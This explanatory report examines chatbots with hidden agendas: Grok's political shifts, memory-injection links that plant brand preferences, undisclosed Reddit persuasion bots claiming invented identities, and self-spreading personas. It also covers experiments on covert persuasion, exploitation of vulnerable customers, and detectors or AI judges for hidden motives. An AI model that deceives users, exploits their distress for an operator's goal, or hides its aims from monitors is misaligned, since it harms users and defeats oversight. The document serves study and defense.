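The July episode is a less clear case of an unintended push than xAI's statement suggests. xAI disowned the praise for Hitler, but part of Grok's political shift was company policy. PolitiFact notes that days before the episode, xAI had openly instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July.

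In the same month, Grok 4 was consulting Musk's opinions without any such instruction. Outsiders noticed because Grok displayed some of its reasoning, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. When someone asked about US immigration policy, the displayed reasoning included a statement that it was searching for Musk's views. It did not do this when asked for the best type of mango. Its system prompt asked for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk's opinions.

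xAI's explanation was that the model, asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked up what its maker or Musk had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who had already written about the searches, documented the repair. By 15 July xAI had added an instruction to give independent analysis and disregard the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. He also recorded a strange after-effect of the previous week. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, so xAI told it to distrust what other people wrote about its identity.

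### Brand preferences in an assistant's memory

The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft described in February 2026 have a less conspicuous effect. The visitor gets the summary she wanted, but if her assistant also follows the link's instruction to remember the company, it may favour that company weeks later in a conversation about something else. Other users who ask the same question will not get the same push unless they have clicked a similar link.

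The companies behind the links were ordinary businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. An event-planning service asked the assistant to remember it as the leading platform in its field, and the most aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Few of the companies would have needed technical skill, because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers.

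Microsoft's security researchers found the links by searching web addresses in email traffic for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". This method can find links even when the chatbot's recommendations look normal, because it doesn't depend on spotting biased ones. But it misses links that nobody emailed and prompts that make the same request in other words. The report gives no start date for the practice, so it is unknown how long it went undetected.

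It is also unclear how much harm the links did. Microsoft used an invented website to show that a click could add an entry to an assistant's list of trusted sources, but its examples of the consequences, such as a finance director committing millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft says it has added filters to its assistant, Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Filtering new prompts does not by itself remove entries the assistant has already saved. Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

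### Undisclosed chatbots on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, language models wrote some of the arguments. University of Zurich researchers ran the accounts without telling the forum's users or moderators. The models posed as invented people who suited the argument. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

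Users of the forum expect replies that try to change their minds, but the researchers hid who was arguing, on whose behalf, and how the replies were produced. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In another, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's mind. For every post, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, used a language model to choose one in a tournament, and posted it after a random delay. The researchers operated the system and chose its aim, with no involvement from the companies that trained the models. They reportedly instructed the models not to give priority to ethical concerns.

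After Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts, using another language model to label the tactics.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93.3% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a study or a law | 74.8% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |
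| Appeals to first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |

The most troubling figure is the 991 comments that claimed first-hand experience, which a language model does not have. Only 59 claimed a formal qualification. Claiming an experience is probably safer for a deceiver, because other users can ask for evidence of a degree but will hesitate to challenge someone's account of an assault.

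Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for cues that exploit mental shortcuts. The most common, found in 43.8% of comments, was using a vivid example as evidence of how often something happens. They describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, although they counted it in only 24.4% of comments, which ranks it fifth of eight. Their labels agreed well with those of two human annotators, but they had revised the labelling instructions using the same examples, so agreement may be lower on other examples. They compared the comments with human arguments described in earlier studies, not with human replies in the same threads. The data do not show which model wrote which comment, so we cannot tell how much the personal profiles contributed.

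It is harder to tell how well the tactics worked. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports the researchers' result that the chatbots were three to six times as persuasive as humans. The university later said that the researchers had decided not to publish, so outsiders have little to check.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. Users found out on 26 April, about five months after the first comments. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*, Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, calls the experiment improper and highly unethical and says that neither Reddit nor the moderators had known about it. Reddit banned the accounts and, in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, said it had improved its automated detection.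 The university gave the study's leader a warning but stood by its approval of the project, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

### Personas that asked people to spread them

In the spring of 2025, some Reddit users announced that their chatbots had awakened. They named them and posted their manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Many also shared short prompts meant to produce a similar character in someone else's chatbot, or longer descriptions that could restore their own. Some campaigned for AI rights. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, collected these cases by hand from hundreds of accounts, possibly more than a thousand. She concluded that chatbot personas were persuading people to promote the personas' interests, including by creating more such personas.

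Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a sudden increase at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o. The timing fits the sycophantic March version better than the notorious update at the end of April. OpenAI also let ChatGPT remember past conversations from 10 April. People with very different backgrounds posted about the same themes, and some were upset to find what they had thought was a private insight in a stranger's post. When Lopez tried some of the shared prompts on the newer GPT-5, about half produced a persona of the kind she was looking for.

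In her preferred explanation, the personas spread without planning to, as a parasite can. A persona that happens to make its user post about it will become more common than one that doesn't. She also considers more alarming possibilities, in which the personas deliberately pursue their own survival. If either account is right, the chatbots were pushing users toward an outcome that OpenAI had not chosen.

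A simpler explanation is that the chatbot mostly reflects the user. Someone interested in mysticism asks whether ChatGPT is conscious, the model, which tends to agree with users, answers as if it were, and its memory carries the story into the next conversation. The shared themes could arise without coordination because these people were talking to the same model and often copying one another's prompts. Lopez herself observed that some personas rejected the spiral ideas and seemed to mirror their users' views.

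Selection would make these experiences look more common on Reddit than they are. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one, that would be 5,000 people, more than enough to fill several forums. A Reddit search finds the people who wanted to post, not the far larger number who shrugged off a mystical remark or never got one.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that she had said too little about what these people believed. The commenter argued that anyone who thinks a conscious being is in distress has an obvious reason to speak up for it, and that doing so is kind, even if misguided, rather than parasitic. Lopez replied that a parasite's host may be happy to help, and that the personas had encouraged their users' sense of self-importance. Only full conversations could show whether the chatbot or the user started this behavior. Lopez had found few transcripts, and in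 those the user had often begun with one of the shared prompts.

Chatbots' confessions do not settle whether they have hidden motives either. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* retells the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant whom ChatGPT encouraged to believe that he was living in a simulation. When he grew suspicious, ChatGPT told him that it had lied and manipulated him, and suggested that he contact the New York Times. This sounds like an admission of a hidden motive, but one would also expect it from a model that agrees with its user, once the user believes that it is manipulating him.

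A better test would try the same model on people with no interest in the subject. A chatbot that mirrors its users should stop mentioning spirals when they bore someone, while one that aims to spread should keep trying to bring them up. Lopez's evidence cannot distinguish the two. The follow-up *Persona Parasitology* starts from a similar complaint, that the parasite comparison had so far described the cases without predicting anything.

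No fix targeted the personas specifically. New cases became less frequent after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, but users protested and OpenAI restored it within days. Lopez suspects that the model contributed to the protests, though people who felt they had lost a friend would have protested anyway.

### How the pushes came to light

| Case | Origin | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
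| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training on user ratings, combined with other changes | Testers had doubts before release; users complained at once | About three days to the first repair |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Training | Users wrote to OpenAI the same month | More than four months until a new default model |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone's unauthorised change to the system prompt | Users | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by accident | Users and xAI | 16 hours |
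| Grok 4 and Musk's views | The model's inference from knowing who made it | Outsiders who read its displayed reasoning | Repaired within the month |
| Brand preferences in memory | Companies promoting themselves | Microsoft's security researchers | Unknown |
| Accounts on Reddit | University researchers | The researchers disclosed it | About five months until users knew |
| Spiral personas | Disputed | Users posted about them; Lopez found the pattern | About five months from the April surge |

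Grok's remarks about South Africa were noticed within hours because they had nothing to do with the questions it was asked. The planted memories and the Reddit comments looked like ordinary advice and argument, and only a targeted search or a confession exposed them. The table includes only pushes that someone discovered, and subtler ones are likely to stay hidden longer, so the average of the last column does not show that hidden pushes usually surface within a few months.

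For the same reason, the table is weak evidence of which origins are most common, since a changed system prompt is easier to find than a slight preference acquired in training. None of these cases involves a chatbot whose training gave it a lasting preference for one company's products. Such chatbots may be rare, or they may be hard to notice because their recommendations look like the washing machine advice.

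## Do users notice when a chatbot has an agenda?

When a user asks for shopping advice, a chatbot's promotion of a brand is harder to notice than Grok's off-topic remarks were. To test whether people notice such an agenda, researchers give a chatbot a known aim, let people use it without telling them about the aim, and then ask what they noticed. The results also show whether a developer could detect a hidden aim from complaints and satisfaction ratings, which are the easiest warning signs to monitor.

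### Selling books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured.

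| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

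A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they saw no bias. The reported scores are averages over all participants, and they are low mainly because most people saw no bias. Only 14.6% of those who talked to the concealed persuader reported any, though 68% of the books named by those who did were sponsored. The published figures imply that about 10% of people who used the neutral chatbot also reported bias, and they did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the concealed persuader persuaded 14 more people in 100 and led about five more in 100 to report bias.

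The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book rather than as a reason to doubt the chatbot's arguments.

Customers may keep a purchase even after learning that the chatbot was promoting it. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, and the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. But the sponsored books came from lists of readers' favourites, so many participants had little to regret. Customers might react more strongly if they had bought a €600 washing machine they didn't need.

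### Ratings of a biased adviser

Advertising inside replies can even make a chatbot more popular. Tang and Shin (2026) summarise an experiment on this in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*. They and three co-authors first described it in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) and later published it as *Ads That Talk Back*. The researchers told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality and gave them ordinary tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. One group used a normal chatbot, a second used one that worked suitable products into its replies, and a third saw the same kind of advertising with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply.

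Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. The size of this advantage is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people per model. The advantage did not appear with the weaker GPT-3.5.

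Tang and Shin report that half of the people shown labelled advertisements did not notice the advertising. This figure comes from a question about the "Sponsored" link, so it mainly shows that people overlook small links. Some participants asked the chatbot directly, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. The participant later called the denial technically true but meant to mislead.

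*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that pushed people toward bad choices. The 233 participants discussed hypothetical purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral adviser tried to help, a second had a hidden aim, and a third had a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

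| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved toward a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned ulterior motives unprompted | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Conflicts: moved toward a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Conflicts: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
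| Conflicts: mentioned ulterior motives unprompted | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral adviser, but the gap remains large.)

In the personal conflicts, users rated the adviser with a hidden aim about as highly as the neutral one, although more than three times as many of its users moved toward a harmful option. A developer comparing only the ratings would not have noticed a problem. The psychological tactics made users more suspicious about purchases but did not make the adviser more effective. This is only suggestive because each group had about 40 people, but it fits the book experiment, where the least noticeable persuader still changed many choices.

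Users' ratings also failed to distinguish a persuasive chatbot from a neutral one in another small experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with both. The persuasive chatbot shifted their judgements, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The participants did not realise it had been trying to persuade them, and they rated the two as equally likable and convincing.

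These results make sense if people rate replies by how helpful they seem. A biased adviser still answers politely and fluently, and users can't tell what is missing unless they know what a neutral adviser would have said. Training the chatbot on these ratings may even strengthen the bias that the developer hoped the ratings would expose.

### Tactics and their effect

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, more manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies did not reliably mean more influence on users. This limits what developers can learn from counting such tactics if users can't alert them to manipulation. Participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read static information cards. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. They gave another version the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive or invent information.

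In the experiments on public policy, the first version used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the second did so in 8.8%. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to sign a petition or donate. In the finance and health experiments, the first version did better on some measures.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A chatbot may also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

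A detector that counted the eight tactics would flag about 303 of every 1,000 replies from the first version and 88 from the second. By that measure, the second would appear less than a third as dangerous, although both influenced people about equally. A developer could therefore train the chatbot to lower this count without reducing its influence.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. They used the methods to score transcripts from PUPPET, a dataset they collected of 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign hidden aim or no hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

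Only one of the nine scores, an overall rating of persuasiveness, was significantly correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The other eight scores, including those for specific manipulative tactics, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. When the researchers instead asked four language models to predict each person's new rating, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46, but the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average.

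The two sets of correlations are not quite comparable because the models that predicted beliefs also used each person's starting belief. That alone helps prediction, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Beliefs rose by only 3.3 points on average, with large variation in both directions, so part of what the detectors failed to predict was probably noise. Still, the study does not support using the number of tactics as a measure of harm.

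A count can also miss the tactic that matters most. In the book experiment, chatbots with open instructions to persuade added caveats or warnings to rival books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points. This difference was the strongest predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book, followed by dull descriptions of the rivals. False praise was rare. The models chose their own tactics, so the experiment doesn't prove that the caveats caused people's choices. But it shows why a detector that checks each statement separately can fail, since every caveat about a rival may be true while similar caveats about the sponsored book are left out.

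### What concealment costs

Hiding an aim can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In the book experiment, telling chatbots to conceal the persuasion lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. Chatbots given this instruction personalised their pitches less and described rival books more fully.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a much larger downside in everyday use. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant followed an instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It argued briefly, at most once per conversation, and only if the subject fitted naturally. The other participants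 used the assistant without this instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of concealed persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

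One reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But even among people who received at least one argument about basic income because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A sentence or two in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

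These results are reassuring about political aims, but less so about commercial ones. Someone who asks which washing machine to buy has raised the subject herself, so a shopping assistant can promote a brand in every relevant conversation without seeming out of place. The results also come from instructions in a system prompt, and Velez and colleagues note that training a model to persuade could make it more effective.

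Users of the concealed persuader agreed slightly more than other users that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They trusted and used it as much as the others did, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Participants had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasion, so ordinary users might be less alert.

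### Does experience or a warning help?

Salvi and colleagues expect more people to notice AI persuasion as they get used to shopping with chatbots. The advertising experiment provides some support for this, since a few experienced users spotted the advertisements at once. One called them fairly obvious because most language models don't behave that way. But 173 of the 179 participants had used ChatGPT before, so experience alone was not enough for most of them to notice. The advertisements would also stop seeming unusual if most chatbots carried them.

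Showing users a chatbot's instructions can make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved their support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no notice, 13.1 when a label identified it as AI, and 6.3 when they also saw its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. This benefit was much clearer than that of the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, perhaps because people could read what the chatbot was going to do.

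General warnings, which don't require knowing the chatbot's particular aim, can also reduce persuasion, as Orchinik and Rand report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people warned about political bias found the model less persuasive, but also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. Developers can't disclose an aim they don't know about, so they can only give general warnings about accidental or planted motives.

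### How much weight can complaints bear?

Users' reports depend on what they already believe as well as on what the chatbot does. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a chatbot that behaved the same way for everyone, yet people who had seen its instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative. Among those who saw no notice, 29.5% later remembered an AI label. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes rampant speculation among users who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. Some complaints about hidden advertising will therefore be mistaken.

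Suppose a shop's chatbot covertly promotes one brand in 1% of conversations, and the shop asks 10,000 customers whether the chatbot seemed biased. At the rates in the book experiment, about 15 of the 100 customers who received the promotion would say yes, and so would about 990 of the 9,900 who didn't. Only about 1.5% of the yes answers would come from customers who had received the promotion. A real shop would never ask most of its users, so it would probably hear from even fewer of those who received the promotion.

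The complaints become more useful if the shop also asks which product the chatbot favoured. About ten of the 15 would name the right brand, while the false alarms would probably be spread over many brands or concentrated on the most popular ones. An unusually large number of complaints about a little-known brand would be worth investigating.

Surveys can also reveal a slight rise in suspicion if the developer randomly gives some users a version without the suspected motive. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users rated the concealed persuader 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations higher on bias and intent to persuade. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,000 people per group. Large developers can easily survey that many, but they need to include the clean version and ask about bias or persuasion. OpenAI also compared versions in its trial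 of the flattering GPT-4o, and users preferred the flattering version.

Developers should therefore investigate specific complaints, especially when several people independently say that a chatbot's agenda benefits the same person or organization. They should not treat high ratings or a lack of complaints as evidence that the chatbot has no hidden motive.

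## Can a hidden motive be recognised by reading a conversation?

When a developer receives a specific complaint, the obvious first step is to read the conversation. Platforms, regulators and browser extensions could also check conversations that nobody has complained about, using AI models to do most of the reading. All of these readers see the customer's messages and the chatbot's replies but not the system prompt or the model's training, so they have to infer a motive from the text.

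Two studies from 2026 measured how well a reader can recognise a hidden motive from a conversation. Jiang and colleagues studied sales goals that an operator had put in the system prompt. Srivastav and colleagues studied ten kinds of covert influence and varied how much they told the reader about what to look for.

### A goal set against the model's own advice

Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, covering 12 areas such as health, insurance and travel. As with the airline voucher, the operator's goal was always the option the model had not favoured when asked neutrally. In about 96% of the pairings of a model with a decision, the model's preference was clear enough for the researchers to use the pairing.

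In each message the customer also disclosed something about herself: that she was anxious, short of money, unfamiliar with the subject or without anyone to ask. A matching message said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. The operator's instructions came in five versions:

- no goal
- an overt goal, which the chatbot had no orders to hide (though the customer never saw it)
- a concealed goal, with orders to write like a neutral adviser
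- a goal described as company policy
- a goal with a promise of 100 points for each success

Fifteen models wrote two replies for every combination, 619,600 in all.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal. The nine open models pushed the overt goal in 54.1% of replies, rising to 62.5% when it was company policy and 69.3% when they could earn points. Orders to conceal the goal cut the rate to 26.2%. GPT-6.1-sol, the one model that did not follow the goal, pushed it almost as rarely under any of these instructions as it did without one (1.4%).

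Twelve of the 15 models used the customer's distress or money trouble to support the goal. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much the overt goal increased exploitation of customers with a problem, then subtracted the increase for customers who had said the opposite. They did this because a chatbot can also exploit good fortune, for instance by telling a customer with money to spare that she can easily afford the upgrade. In the open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. Having nobody to ask made no difference, and the models exploited people who knew little about the subject slightly less than people who knew a lot.

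Some replies were dangerous. The researchers gave Gemini-3.6-Flash the goal of getting a customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to the emergency room. It told the anxious customer that rest in a dark room was best for her because she felt so overwhelmed. GPT-5.4-mini reacted to vulnerability in the opposite way. It pushed the overt goal in 31.3% of replies, but appealed to customers' money trouble less often than to their financial comfort. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the $120 seat selection it was supposed to sell.

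### Recognising exploitation and finding its source

Jiang and colleagues split the reader's work into three tasks. The first is to pick out, from all replies, those that push an option by exploiting what the customer disclosed. The other two tasks cover only replies that push an option. In the second, the reader separates exploitation from ordinary salesmanship. In the third, called attribution, the reader judges whether an operator's goal was behind the push.

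The researchers trained small language models as detectors for each task, using examples generated by open models that had been given an overt goal. An outside investigator could produce training examples the same way, but could not obtain a suspicious company's instructions. The researchers tested the detectors on new decisions, on other versions of the instructions and on six closed models from OpenAI and Google. Half the replies in each test set were positive cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

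On the second task, the best detector was right 79% of the time when it read only the reply, and 83% when it also read the customer's message. When the researchers simply asked AI models whether the reply used the customer's situation to push an option, the models were right at most 62% of the time on average. A much simpler method, which counts words and pairs of words, did about as well. So exploitation leaves traces in the text, but a detector needs examples to learn to recognise them.

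The customer's message helps because the same sentence can be exploitative or kind, depending on her situation. The researchers tested this by reversing what the customer disclosed about her situation and leaving the reply unchanged. In thousands of cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitation. A detector that saw only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, while one trained on such pairs and shown both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time. Many of the altered conversations read oddly, but the second detector was almost as accurate on those that seemed natural.

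Detectors also missed more exploitation where it was likely to do harm. In the open models' replies, the detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes when customers were short of money, compared with 10.4% when they said money was no issue. The researchers suspect that comforting a worried person and exploiting her worry involve similar words. A detector may also fail when customers disclose a kind of problem it wasn't trained on. The models tended to promise relief to anxious customers and to present the cost as a saving or an investment to those with money trouble, so a detector that has learned one of these tactics may not recognise the other.

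Attribution is a different problem, as the next table shows. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen positive reply above a randomly chosen negative one. 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

| Question about a push | Models that wrote the replies | Overt goal | Concealed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exploit what the customer disclosed? | Open | 88.6% | 89.4% |
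| | Closed | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| Is an operator's goal behind it? | Open | 94.9% | 61.2% |
| | Closed | 93.7% | 53.3% |

Adding one instruction to hide the goal made identifying the source of a push little better than guessing, but barely affected the detection of exploitation. Two human annotators also struggled, correctly judging the source of 50 concealed pushes in 56% and 66% of cases. When the operator told the chatbot to give only plain facts in a calm tone, the detector scored 48%.

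Training the detector on more kinds of instruction helps. When Jiang and colleagues trained it on a mixture that included concealed goals, its score on the closed models' concealed pushes rose from 53% to 84%. Most of this gain depends on including examples of hidden goals in the training. When the mixture included the company-policy and points versions but no concealed goals, the score on the open models' concealed pushes stayed at about 60%. Training on other ways of hiding a goal, such as writing like a caring friend, raised it to about 82%. An investigator therefore needs to anticipate roughly how operators hide their goals, but doesn't need their exact wording.

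Even the 84% may overstate how well attribution would work on real companies. In the study, the chatbots without a goal had no instructions about tone except to write as in a live chat, so a detector could learn to recognise the tone that comes with hiding a goal instead of the goal itself. There is some reason to suspect this, because a detector trained on the plain-facts replies recognised other plain-facts replies almost perfectly but scored below chance on overt pushes. Such a detector could wrongly flag an honest shop that asks its chatbot to stick to plain facts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead make operators register their commercial goals, so that attribution would only require looking them up.

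The researchers also tested only goals that went against the model's own recommendation, so they don't know what happens when a goal agrees with it, a case that matters commercially. If a model already favours the brand a shop wants to sell, the shop's instruction may change the reply very little, leaving hardly anything for a detector to find.

### Judges that don't know what to look for

Jiang and colleagues' detectors had a narrow target. An investigator of an unknown motive cannot be sure whether to look for a favoured brand, a political slant or something nobody has thought of. Srivastav and colleagues tested how much this matters, using their ten categories of hidden intentions:

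- vague answers that avoid commitment
- false claims of expertise
- needless refusals
- invented consensus
- unsafe computer code
- covert promotion of products
- political slant
- flattery and agreement that reinforce the user's beliefs
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation

A vague answer or a piece of unsafe code need not serve any consistent purpose. One advantage of the experiment, though, is that the researchers knew which replies were supposed to contain the behaviour. They set up two small open models to show it on chosen topics and answer normally otherwise. For example, the models promoted Mercedes when asked about cars and refused to discuss pizza. With 400 questions per category, this gave 4,000 replies, about half of them with a hidden intention.

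The researchers first tried classifiers trained on examples. These did well on familiar topics but often failed to detect the same behaviour on new ones. They also flagged innocent answers that resembled the training examples. The researchers then asked ten AI models to judge the replies. In one version, the judge received a description of the specific category. In another, it received only general advice, such as to look for biased framing or unwarranted authority. In a third, three of the judges received all ten definitions at once.

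| Judge | Errors | Told the category | Given all ten definitions | Told neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Innocent replies flagged | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| | Guilty replies missed | 12% | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | Innocent replies flagged | 11% | 21% | 10% |
| | Guilty replies missed | 18% | 18% | 27% |
| o3 | Innocent replies flagged | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| | Guilty replies missed | 22% | 33% | 52% |

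All three judges did best overall when they knew the category. Without that information, OpenAI's o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering, missed more than half of the guilty replies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed only 2%, but it flagged 66% of the innocent replies. When the researchers read the reasoning of the third judge, Qwen's QwQ-32B, they found that it often rationalised manipulative replies as harmless.

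The miss rates behind these averages differ widely between categories. When GPT-5.4 was not told the category, it missed 99.5% of the deliberately vague replies, which is perhaps understandable because careful people also hedge. Excluding those replies, its average miss rate would be about 19% instead of 27%.

Covert product promotion, the category closest to the washing-machine example, is an exception to the overall pattern. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 specifically about commercial manipulation, it missed 51% of the replies that promoted a brand and wrongly flagged 17.5% of innocent replies. With only the general advice, it missed 13.5% and wrongly flagged 26.5%. A reply that praises a Mercedes contains no evidence that anyone profits from the praise, which may be why GPT-5.4 missed more of these replies when it was asked to look for a commercial interest.

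Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not close the gap. In their comparison, GPT-5.4 made fewer false accusations than GPT-4.1 but missed more hidden motives. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and newer models are now available. But the difficulty the researchers describe next does not depend on any particular model.

### Why most flags are wrong when pushes are rare

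About half the replies in this test contained a hidden push. In ordinary use, far fewer would, so a flag would be more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies contain a hidden push, and that GPT-5.4 reads a million of the chatbot's replies without knowing what to look for. Of the 10,000 replies with a hidden push, it misses 27%, or 2,700, and flags the other 7,300. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990,000 replies, which is 99,000. Altogether, 7,300 of the 106,300 flagged replies contain a hidden push, so its precision is about 7%.

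The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule:

precision = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prevalence, t is the share of guilty replies that the judge catches and f is the false positive rate. The first part of the denominator is the share of all replies that the judge flags correctly, and the second is the share that it flags wrongly. With GPT-5.4's error rates, the formula gives the following results:

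| Prevalence | Correct flags per million replies | False flags per million replies | Precision | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 365,000 | 50,000 | 88% | 73% |
| 10% | 73,000 | 90,000 | 45% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 7,300 | 99,000 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 730 | 99,900 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

For half the flags to be right at a prevalence of 1%, the judge could wrongly flag only 7,300 of the 990,000 innocent replies, which is the number of guilty replies it correctly flagged. That is a false positive rate of about 0.7%, and GPT-5.4's rate was about 14 times as high. Catching more guilty replies would help much less than lowering that rate. If the judge caught all 10,000 but still wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent ones, the share of its flags that were right would rise only to about 9%.

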